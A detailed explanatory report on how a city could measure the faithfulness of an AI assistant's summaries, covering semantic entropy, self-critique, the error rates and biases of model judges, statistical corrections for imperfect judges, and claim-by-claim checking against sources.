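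| What the test covered | AUROC of semantic entropy | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Short factual and medical answers | 0.65–0.88 | *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* |
| Errors that varied between samples | 0.82–0.92 | Tan and colleagues |
| Errors repeated in every sample | 0.36–0.54 | Tan and colleagues |
| Common misconceptions | 0.58 | *The Confidence Manifold* |
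| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.51–0.61 | Li and colleagues |
| Summaries | 0.52–0.56 | Li and colleagues |

The poor result on repeated errors follows almost directly from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors for which every sample meant the same thing, so the entropy was already near its minimum and no correct answer could score much lower. The frequency of such errors is more informative than this result.

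The last two rows are closest to the city's task. Length probably explains part of the weakness on summaries. Two accurate summaries may select different facts, so that neither implies the other and the program counts them as different answers. SelfCheckGPT, an older method, compares the main answer with the other samples one sentence at a time. Its entailment version scored 0.59 to 0.70 on the same summaries. The city would probably do better to check individual claims than whole summaries. These tests used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and took their labels from GPT-4o mini, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

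*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) supplements the samples with the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, but reports that errors made with consistent confidence remain hard to identify. Another option is to reword the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from those that persist across wordings. Rewording could help the city if one phrasing leads the assistant to the wrong column, but not if every phrasing does.

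### Self-critique

In self-critique, the program gives the model its own answer and prompts it to find faults and write a revision. Unless the program adds information, any improvement has to come from the model reprocessing the same material.

Self-critique sometimes helps a lot. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five model set-ups on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Self-critique raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also found that an explicit critique improved small models' mathematics in most settings, though often by only two or three points.

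On other tasks, revision did more damage. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Stav and colleagues found larger gains on tasks where answers were easier to verify. They did not test summarisation, which has no equivalent of checking a solution by substituting it back into the puzzle.

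The effect of self-correction also depends on the method and the quality of the first answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared several methods on DeepSeek-V3. Self-Refine improved four of six reported scores, by up to 20 points, while a version of Reflexion lowered all six, by up to 25. Hong and colleagues found that a basic self-correction prompt reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o's database queries from 55.9% to 55.0%, while a gentler prompt raised it to 58.2%. When they applied the gentler prompt to a stronger system's queries, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 61.3%. Models tend to change answers when asked to correct them, even when nothing is wrong, so they can introduce more errors when more of the first answers are correct.

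Self-critique can improve answers, but the evidence doesn't support adding it to every system by default. A team should count the right answers it spoils as well as the wrong ones it fixes. More specific questions and additional evidence may help the critic. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite written procedures in a structured form, then check the result against the original piece by piece and with invented test cases. Without this validation, performance fell by 16 percentage points. The method in *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* gives the critic the results of running the query, and the revisions added 2 to 3 points to a standard measure of answer quality.

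The city could ask its assistant which column each figure came from, rather than whether the summary is right. But a model that misread the column headings once may misread them again. Singh and Vempati kept the checks for their physics program in ordinary code because the small models they used were the least reliable part of the system.

### Why a consistent slant passes

Semantic checks can miss a slant that appears in every summary. Suppose the assistant gives the tenants most of a paragraph and the landlords one clause whenever it summarises the hearing. The fields still agree with one another, the identifiers exist, and any database queries run. If the city compares each new summary with earlier ones, the similarity is high because the earlier ones lean the same way.

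Repeated sampling doesn't help either. *H* depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on the content of the answers. If all ten summaries make the same points, *H* is 0 whether those points favour the tenants or the landlords. Ding notes that, in general, a model's samples can agree because they share a bias. The experiments behind this point used science and mathematics questions, not political ones, but the formula works the same way for both.

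Self-critique might catch a summary that is more one-sided than the assistant's usual work. It is much less likely to catch a bias in the usual work, because the same model that gave the landlords only one clause also reviews whether that was enough. A rule that counts the words given to each side would flag this summary, but the assistant could satisfy it by giving the landlords a full paragraph of weak arguments.

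## When does one model's verdict on another's output count as evidence?

A city that doubts its assistant's reviews of the assistant's own summaries can use a model judge, a second language model that grades outputs against written instructions. The judge's verdicts count as evidence about the summaries only once people have measured the judge's error rates.

The judge's prompt contains the instructions, the output and sometimes reference material, such as the source document or a correct answer. The judge returns a label or a score. In a pairwise comparison it picks the better of two outputs, and in direct assessment it rates one output on a scale. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study judges that work through a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. One of the city's criteria might be "Does the cited document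 give this figure for the same group of tenancies?" To check this, the judge needs the housing report in its prompt as well as the summary. It could then notice that a 14% rise covers only new leases.

### Measuring a judge against people

The team first writes the criterion precisely enough that two readers would usually apply it the same way. Qualified people then label a gold set without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its own labelling form displayed the verdict, which draws labellers towards it. The team revises the judge's instructions using one part of the gold set and measures the miss rate and false alarm rate on a held-out part. Error rates measured on the tuning examples would be too low, because the team fitted the instructions to them.

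In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for a judge that looks for security flaws in code. They test the judge on secure programs and on near-identical ones with a single known flaw, and revise its instructions when it makes systematic errors. The judge was 86% accurate in an audit against expert labels. Starting with planted flaws takes little effort, but they may be easier to spot than the errors a model makes by itself.

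Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests about 100 examples as a practical minimum for an early-stage system and recommends recording the exact versions of prompts and models. The team should measure the judge again when the judge or the assistant changes, and a change of prompt alone can be reason enough. In one of Commey's tests, adding generic rules to the prompt cut a model's passes on a citation task from 26 to 9 out of 30. If an assistant starts making different mistakes, the judge may also miss more of them.

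Raw agreement with the readers is a poor summary of a judge's quality. If 95% of summaries are faithful, a judge that passes everything agrees with the readers 95% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judge that passes everything has *p*ₒ = *p*ₑ = 0.95, so its κ is 0, while perfect agreement would give 1. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, where people chose between two chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 85% raw agreement but a κ of only 0.51, and the other judges had similar gaps. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties. Rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B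 came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on a set of questions with objectively correct answers. The city should therefore test candidate judges on its own summaries.

### Correcting the count

The share of summaries that a judge flags is usually not the share that are bad. Write *f* for the flagged share, π for the true share of bad summaries, *m* for the miss rate and *a* for the false alarm rate. The flags consist of bad summaries that the judge caught and good ones that it flagged by mistake:

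$$f = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)a$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{f-a}{1-m-a}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. Suppose the city's judge flags 4% of summaries and has a miss rate of 40%:

| False alarm rate | Calculation | True rate |
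|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.03 / 0.59 | 5.1% |
| 3% | 0.01 / 0.57 | 1.8% |

The raw 4% is too low in the first case and too high in the second, where about three quarters of the flagged summaries are fine.

The city has to estimate both error rates from its gold set, which adds uncertainty. With *n* judged summaries, and *n*₁ bad and *n*₀ good ones in the gold set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

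$$\frac{1}{(1-m-a)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,a(1-a)}{n_0} + \frac{\pi^2\,m(1-m)}{n_1}\right]$$

Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 live summaries, and the gold set has 400 good summaries and 100 bad ones. If the judge wrongly flagged 4 of the 400, the estimate is 5.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. If it wrongly flagged 12, the estimate is 1.8%, with an interval of zero to about 4.5%. The city would need more human labels to narrow these intervals. Grading more live summaries would barely help, because it shrinks only the first term in the brackets, which is already small.

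The estimate also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator 1 − *m* − *a* approaches zero. At zero, the judge flags good and bad summaries at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information. Very small gold sets can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the correction to a film catalogue where one of the two error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

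A judge that flags nothing is not good evidence that the outputs are free of failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge in a live transaction service that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported none in one batch. If a judge raises no flags and is known to raise no false alarms, the formula that corrects the failure rate for the judge's errors gives zero whether the judge misses 10% of failures or 80%. A person therefore has to read a sample of the outputs. The problem is worse for detectors of very rare harms.

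The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on live summaries as on the gold set. Lee and colleagues show that the two do not need to contain the same share of bad summaries, so a gold set that is 20% bad can be used for an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time. The city can therefore collect extra bad examples, but not by searching among the summaries the judge flagged, because that would leave out the bad summaries the judge misses.

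A judge's error rates on one assistant's answers may not apply to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two models' answers to difficult biology questions. The value of 1 − *m* − *a* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Fiedler also found a case where using one set of error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was better. If the city replaces the model behind its assistant, it needs new labels even if it keeps the judge.

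### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. Suppose readers label 500 random live summaries and find that 6% are unfaithful. The judge flags 5% of these 500 but only 4% of the other 10,000. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly more bad summaries than usual, so the estimate should come down. With *y* for the readers' rate, the formula is

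$$\hat{\pi} = y + \lambda\,(f_{\text{others}} - f_{\text{labelled}})$$

The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate, so a judge has more influence when its verdicts match the readers' labels more closely. With λ at 0.7, the estimate is 6% + 0.7 × (4% − 5%) = 5.3%. If the verdicts were unrelated to the labels, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the readers' rate of 6%.

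Adding a judge's verdicts to human labels improves the estimate moderately when the judge misses 40% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If about 5% of summaries are bad, human labels on 500 random summaries give an interval of about ±1.9 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts narrows it to about ±1.5 points, which would otherwise take about 350 more labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of combining its verdicts with human labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

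These labels must come from a random sample of the current assistant's outputs. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of bad outputs differs between the labelled and unlabelled sets, so the gold set with extra bad examples is unsuitable. At least with the basic method, staff also can't choose what to label next based on what they have just found. Several recent extensions allow this, including *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

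### Position and length

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the city's task. Four models summarised 200 science articles from The Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs and saw each pair in both orders. Swapping two summaries can't change which one is better, so a verdict that flips is wrong in at least one order. When the judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of their verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the result when a judge finds little else to separate two summaries. Allowing ties and making the judge assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to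 65%.

The size of position bias varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%, and the difference ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Individual verdicts can change when the answers are swapped even if a judge's average bias is small, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) kept their verdicts after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal the problem. Two of Norman and colleagues' judges gave almost the same verdicts every time but had position biases of more than 10 points.

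The city can run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes, although this also discards any real preference the judge had. Grading one summary at a time against a rubric avoids the effect of order.

The evidence on whether judges favour longer outputs is less clear. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because a longer summary can include more of what a reader needs. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and people did so 60.2% of the time. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some judges preferred answers padded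 with extra text, while Claude leaned towards the shorter version and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The city could pad a few dozen of its own summaries and see whether its judge's scores rise.

### A judge's own outputs and its own family

Researchers disagree about how much language models favour their own outputs when used as judges. A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, or because it can't identify the better one, and a good experiment has to rule out both explanations.

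Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or code passed a test, and looked only at outputs that failed. On coding problems, most of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.8 times as often, and GPT-5 did so 20 times as often. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly overall, so its ratio compares errors that were mostly very rare. On instruction-following tasks, the effect was statistically clear for only two judges. On a set of medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, but this was measured against a majority vote of other judges because no independent answers existed.

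*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) makes much of the evidence that judge models favour their own answers look weaker. It reran four earlier studies with an added control. Where a judge had compared its own wrong answer with a better one, the control replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally wrong answer. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it was misjudging a hard question rather than favouring itself. Such errors accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average. Some self-preference remained, and most of the models were fairly old.

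In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so judges couldn't recognise a model by its writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. The city should therefore not tell the judge which model wrote an output, although a judge that is the same model as the assistant may still repeat the assistant's misreadings.

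A judge's bias towards models from its own family is harder to measure, because a strong family's answers should win more often anyway. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from all four, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers. Each family's answers did better with the judge from that family than with the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 overall. Adjusting for how predictable each text was to the judge reduced the effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it. *CAREBench* (2026), which grades responses to child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of family bias. Choosing a judge from a different family is still a simple precaution.

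### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

Using several judges from different companies should cancel out their individual biases if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli tested this by having nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking a claim against its source. Each pair of sentences had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

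The judges tended to be wrong on the same items. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

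Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors match the view of a sizeable minority. The error rates would probably be lower for a plain question, such as whether the housing report contains a figure. The city could still be misled if it checked its judge against other judges instead of against readers, because an error they all shared would count as correct. In Pombal and colleagues' instruction-following tests, though, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

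### When the human raters disagree

The correction formula treats the readers' labels as true, but readers often disagree. Five people labelled each response in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. A judge's score that seems poor may therefore be close to the level of agreement between people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the judge's agreement with an expert on one classification task was κ = 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts.

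Some disagreements come from a vague criterion. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used judges to check whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. The same issue would arise for the city if a summary said rents "soared" when they rose 4%. The city should decide whether that counts as unfaithful, write the decision into the criterion and have the readers relabel the affected summaries.

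Raters can still disagree when the criterion is clear. Researchers often compare the judge with the median of the raters' scores, which is easier to match than any one person's scores because it smooths out individual quirks. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead compare each human rater with the median of the others, and use that level of agreement as the standard for the judge. They reanalysed three studies of judges that rated code and its documentation, and found that the best judge in each study fell below the human standard overall. On code summaries that divided the raters, GPT-4 Turbo had seemed to do better than people, but a human put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with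 high and low agreement.

Raters can also mark every label they consider reasonable. On an ordinary form, a reader who finds both "faithful" and "unfaithful" defensible has to choose one, and that choice may carry little information about the summary. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that accounted for multiple reasonable labels.

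How well a judge agrees with human raters also depends on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures judges separately against different groups of annotators. If the city's landlords and tenants label summaries differently, averaging their labels would hide the difference, and a judge could match the average while agreeing with only one group. This matters especially for judges of even-handedness, because the raters' politics may affect their labels.

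### When a judge is worth using

The main argument for model judges is scale. Commey's rough figures, drawn from earlier studies, suggest that grading 1,000 outputs takes people several days and costs over $1,000, while a judge takes a few hours and costs $10 to $50. Judges can also agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour by AI models, a judge matched six annotators' labels 86.7% of the time, with a κ of 0.71, within 0.05 of the agreement among the annotators. Judges are best suited to narrow yes-or-no criteria that people already apply consistently.

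A judge does not always make an estimate more precise. With 500 labels and 10,000 verdicts, the city's corrected estimate was 5.1%, with an interval of about 3% to 7%. The interval would have been about as wide if its readers had labelled 500 random live summaries without the judge and found the same rate. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15% in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are bad, and below about 4% when only 5% are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, but GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

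The judge starts saving work next month, when the city can use it to grade new summaries without labelling another 500. This works as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, which staff can check by labelling a smaller random sample. The judge can also check every summary before a resident reads it so that staff can correct the ones it flags, but at a 40% miss rate, four in ten unfaithful summaries would still reach residents.

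## How can a text be shown to be faithful to its sources?

Most tests of faithfulness split a summary into separate claims and check each one against the source. A single verdict on the whole summary doesn't show which sentence to correct, and a grader can easily overlook one wrong figure in a page of accurate text. Checking each claim works well for finding invented or distorted statements, but it doesn't show whether the summary left out something important or whether the source was reliable.

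### Checking one claim at a time

The standard procedure has four steps. The checker, a person or a program, first splits the text into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to judge separately. It then looks for the passage in the source that bears on each claim. Next, it decides whether the source supports, contradicts or doesn't mention the claim. Finally, it combines the verdicts into a score.

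Splitting a text into claims can itself introduce errors. "Tenants said that rising rents had pushed families out" must not become "Rising rents pushed families out", because the transcript shows only that tenants said so. If the ordinance caps rents only in buildings from before 1990, that condition has to stay in the same claim as the cap.

Support for a claim is harder to find when it is spread across several passages. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) counts a statement as faithful if the source states it or if it follows from the source by valid deduction, including from two passages combined. Suppose the housing report puts the average rent at $1,500 a month and the ordinance caps increases at 3% a year. Together, the two documents imply that the cap would limit the increase on an average rent to $45 a month. A program that compares this claim with one passage at a time will find no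 support for it.

Here is an invented five-sentence summary, checked against the city's three documents:

| Sentence | Documents cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Average rents rose 4% last year. | Housing report | Supported |
| 2. The ordinance would cap increases at 3% a year in buildings built before 1990. | Ordinance, housing report | Supported by the ordinance; the housing report doesn't mention the cap |
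| 3. Landlords said a cap would discourage repairs. | Ordinance | Supported, but by the transcript |
| 4. Tenants said that rising rents had pushed families out and that children had changed schools. | Transcript | Both claims supported |
| 5. The cap would start in January, and the mayor supports it. | Ordinance | Start date contradicted (the ordinance says July); no document mentions the mayor's view |

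The support rate is the share of claims that the sources support. Sentences 4 and 5 contain two claims each, so there are seven claims in all. The documents support five of them, or 71%.

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their own cited documents fully support. Sentences 1, 2 and 4 pass, so recall is 3 out of 5 (60%). Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Three of the summary's six citations do, so precision is 50%. Under some definitions, a citation also counts if it supplies a necessary part of the evidence, as both documents would for the $45 claim.

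Sentence 3 lowers both citation scores but not the support rate. It is faithful, and staff can fix it by changing the citation. The start date in sentence 5 lowers all three scores and could lead a tenant to refuse a lawful increase in February.

The error rate also depends on whether the checker counts claims or whole summaries. If 2% of claims are unsupported, each summary has 20 claims and errors are independent, about a third of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). A city could therefore report that 98% of its assistant's claims are supported or that a third of its summaries contain an unsupported claim. The share of affected summaries would be lower if errors clustered in a few of them.

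When a checker is imperfect, averaging its sentence scores can be a better test of a summary's faithfulness than taking the lowest score, even though in principle one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Faujdar and Kadvani compared each sentence of a summary with every part of the source, and found that the average ranked summaries better than the lowest score (0.683 against 0.633, where 0.5 is chance). This is probably because a noisy checker has many chances to give a sentence a low score by mistake when a faithful summary is long.

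### Who or what decides whether a passage supports a claim

The simplest check is to search the cited document for the quotation beside each claim. If the exact string isn't there, the assistant has invented or altered it, unless only the formatting differs. To allow for such differences, the system in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* tries an exact match first and then a near match, scored by similarity. Near matching tolerates stray hyphens and line breaks, but it can also accept "14%" in place of "4%". Both kinds of match only test whether the quotation is in the document, so a separate check has to compare the claim with the quotation.

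Counting shared words is a poor way to check whether a text is faithful to its sources. Faujdar and Kadvani tested ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It separated faithful from unfaithful short answers to questions quite well, with a score of 0.817, but only because they treated more overlap with the source as a sign of a false answer. Treating overlap as a sign of faithfulness would have ranked the answers almost backwards. ChatGPT had written the false answers to be plausible, and they tended to share more words with the source than the true ones did.

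An entailment model is a language model, often a small one, trained to decide whether one text implies another. Its usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, which match the three possible verdicts on a claim. Faujdar and Kadvani used one that checks about four texts per second on a laptop. It scored 0.795 on short answers and 0.713 on dialogue, but did little better than chance on summaries when given only the start of each source. The score on summaries rose from 0.507 with 400 characters of source to 0.629 with 1,600, then fell to 0.577 with 3,200, by which point the input was longer than the model could handle well.

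The city can largely avoid this problem by giving the entailment model the quotation and its surrounding paragraph instead of the whole report. The paragraph helps because a heading or condition just outside the quotation can change its meaning, for example by limiting a figure to new leases.

A team can also train a detector to mark the unsupported words in an answer. The best-known test for this is RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from retrieved documents in which people marked every word that the documents didn't support. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model that takes a request, the sources and the answer, and returns the unsupported passages. It had an F1 score of 81.8 on RAGTruth at deciding whether an answer contained any unsupported passages. F1 combines the share of bad answers caught with the share of flags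 that are right, so a detector with 82% on both would score 82.

Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder than detecting that an answer contains an error. On a broader test of documents, program code and the output of software tools, the same detector's F1 for the marked characters was 0.689 out of 1. On code alone it scored 0.60, while the two large general-purpose models that Kovács and colleagues used as judges, without training them for the task, scored at most 0.22. The result on code is weak evidence of how well such judges would check a housing report. Kovács and colleagues also created the errors in the new test items by having a model change a small part of a correct answer. This method shows exactly where each error is, but the errors may differ from those models make unprompted. The result on RAGTruth is more relevant to the city.

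A model judge can handle longer chains of evidence, especially if it can look things up. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built one to check answers that cite web sources. One model extracts the claims and their citations. Another searches for evidence in up to five rounds and can open full web pages and PDFs. The program then keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. The judge gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source exists and is correctly described, and on whether it supports the claim.

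To test the judge, two postgraduates worked through ten answers about research papers, containing just over 120 claims:

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with both | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An older judge that reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

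The six-point gap between the two judges amounts to about seven claims, so it is weak evidence by itself. But the explanation is plausible, because a search snippet rarely includes the table or footnote that settles a detailed claim. A judge that sees only snippets may therefore reject true claims or accept false ones.

Researchers still measure the other methods against human annotation, which is slow. The postgraduates' work took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. Trained annotators can agree closely even on difficult material. For GRACE, Pham and colleagues had ten models answer questions from supplied passages and explain their reasoning step by step. In 79.2% of cases, three model judges agreed unanimously on whether a step was faithful. Human annotators then labelled 437 explanations chosen because the judges had disagreed about them, and reached a κ of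 0.82 on faithfulness and 0.75 on the type of error.

The city could combine these methods by running the exact search on every quotation, having an entailment model or a judge compare each claim with the passage around its quotation, and having readers mark up a random sample of summaries. The readers' labels would show how often the automatic checks are wrong, and the city could correct its estimates accordingly.

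### Why labels for faithfulness and correctness can't be swapped

All of these methods need labelled examples, and the labels depend on the question the labellers answered. Many datasets use the word "hallucination" both for a claim that the source doesn't support and for a claim that is false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of confusing the two.

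They compare answers with a reference *R*, here a short model answer. Write *R* ⊨ *c* when the reference provides enough evidence for a claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when it contradicts the claim. An answer then fails each test under these conditions:

$$\text{unfaithful: some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$\text{incorrect: some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and false}$$

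The two tests give different results for true additions. If the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reference is "George Eliot", the answer "George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Ann Evans" is correct but unfaithful.

The study took 300 general-knowledge questions and had three small models answer each of them. A person labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, looking things up when the reference wasn't enough. A second person labelled 300 of them independently, and the two agreed well (κ = 0.81). Seven model judges then graded the answers, once with instructions that described faithfulness to the reference and once with instructions that described correctness. Adding up the published error counts for three of the judges gives these rates:

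| Judge | Correct answers flagged: faithfulness instructions | Correct answers flagged: correctness instructions | Incorrect answers passed: faithfulness instructions | Incorrect answers passed: correctness instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

With the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers. An entailment model that compared each answer with the reference flagged 468.

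Two further experiments support the explanation that the judges were objecting to true additions. When Valjakka and colleagues deleted the additions from a set of answers, the false alarm rate under the faithfulness instructions fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also lengthened the faithfulness instructions and shortened the correctness ones. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the longer version brought no detectable improvement and the shorter one performed no worse, so the difference came from the criterion rather than the amount of detail in the prompt.

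These flags count as errors only because the study measured correctness. Many of them were probably right by the strict definition of faithfulness, but the number is unknown because the study had no human labels for faithfulness. The ranking of the judges might reverse for the city. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its verdicts least, which suggests that it accepted many true additions even with the faithfulness instructions. That helped in this study, but a city that promises residents only what the documents contain would want a judge to flag a true remark about the mayor's veto if the documents don't mention it.

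The gold set can contain the same confusion. If the city asks its readers "Is this summary right?", they will approve true claims that the documents don't support, and a judge that applies the strict definition will seem to raise many false alarms. The staff might then loosen the judge's instructions until it agrees with the wrong labels. The readers' form should ask whether the three documents support the claim, and have a separate box for whether it is true.

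The same hallucination detector could get different scores on the same answers, because published evaluations use different thresholds for counting an answer as correct. According to Valjakka and colleagues, one evaluation required a ROUGE-L overlap with the reference above 0.3, and others used 0.5.

### What a perfect support rate misses

The support rate counts errors only among the claims a summary makes, so it can't detect omissions, and an assistant can raise its score by writing less. For example, a summary that says only "Average rents rose 4% last year" has a support rate of 100% if the source supports that claim. HalluHard checks a fixed number of claims from each answer, which makes long and short answers easier to compare but still doesn't measure omissions.

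To find omissions, a checker has to work from the source to the summary. Before seeing any summaries, readers could list the points in the source that a resident needs, then count how many each summary reports correctly. Suppose they list eight: the rise in rents, the level of the cap, the buildings it covers, the start date, the landlords' main argument, the tenants' main argument, an exemption for landlords with fewer than four units, and the fine for breaking the rule. The five-sentence summary gives the wrong start date and leaves out the exemption and the fine, so it reports five of the eight correctly, a coverage of 62.5%.

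Coverage depends on the list, and reasonable people will write different lists. The city could have two readers write theirs separately, then keep the points they share and record the ones they dispute. If the omissions fall mainly on one side of the debate, they also suggest political slant.

A text may omit information by falsely saying that the source doesn't contain it. GRACE includes steps that make this mistake among its error types. To test a summary's claim that "The ordinance sets no fines", a checker must search the whole ordinance. An entailment model given only one paragraph may well find no contradiction.

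Lost qualifications are easier to define than to detect. GRACE has a category for conclusions stronger than the source allows, such as those that treat a possibility as certain or a qualified statement as a general rule. Suppose the housing report says that rents "may have risen by about 4%", based on a survey that few landlords answered, and the summary says that they rose 4%. Strictly, the source doesn't support this claim, and a careful reader should mark it as unfaithful. A search for the figure would miss the error, and a judge might too, unless it is instructed to count a dropped "may" as an error.

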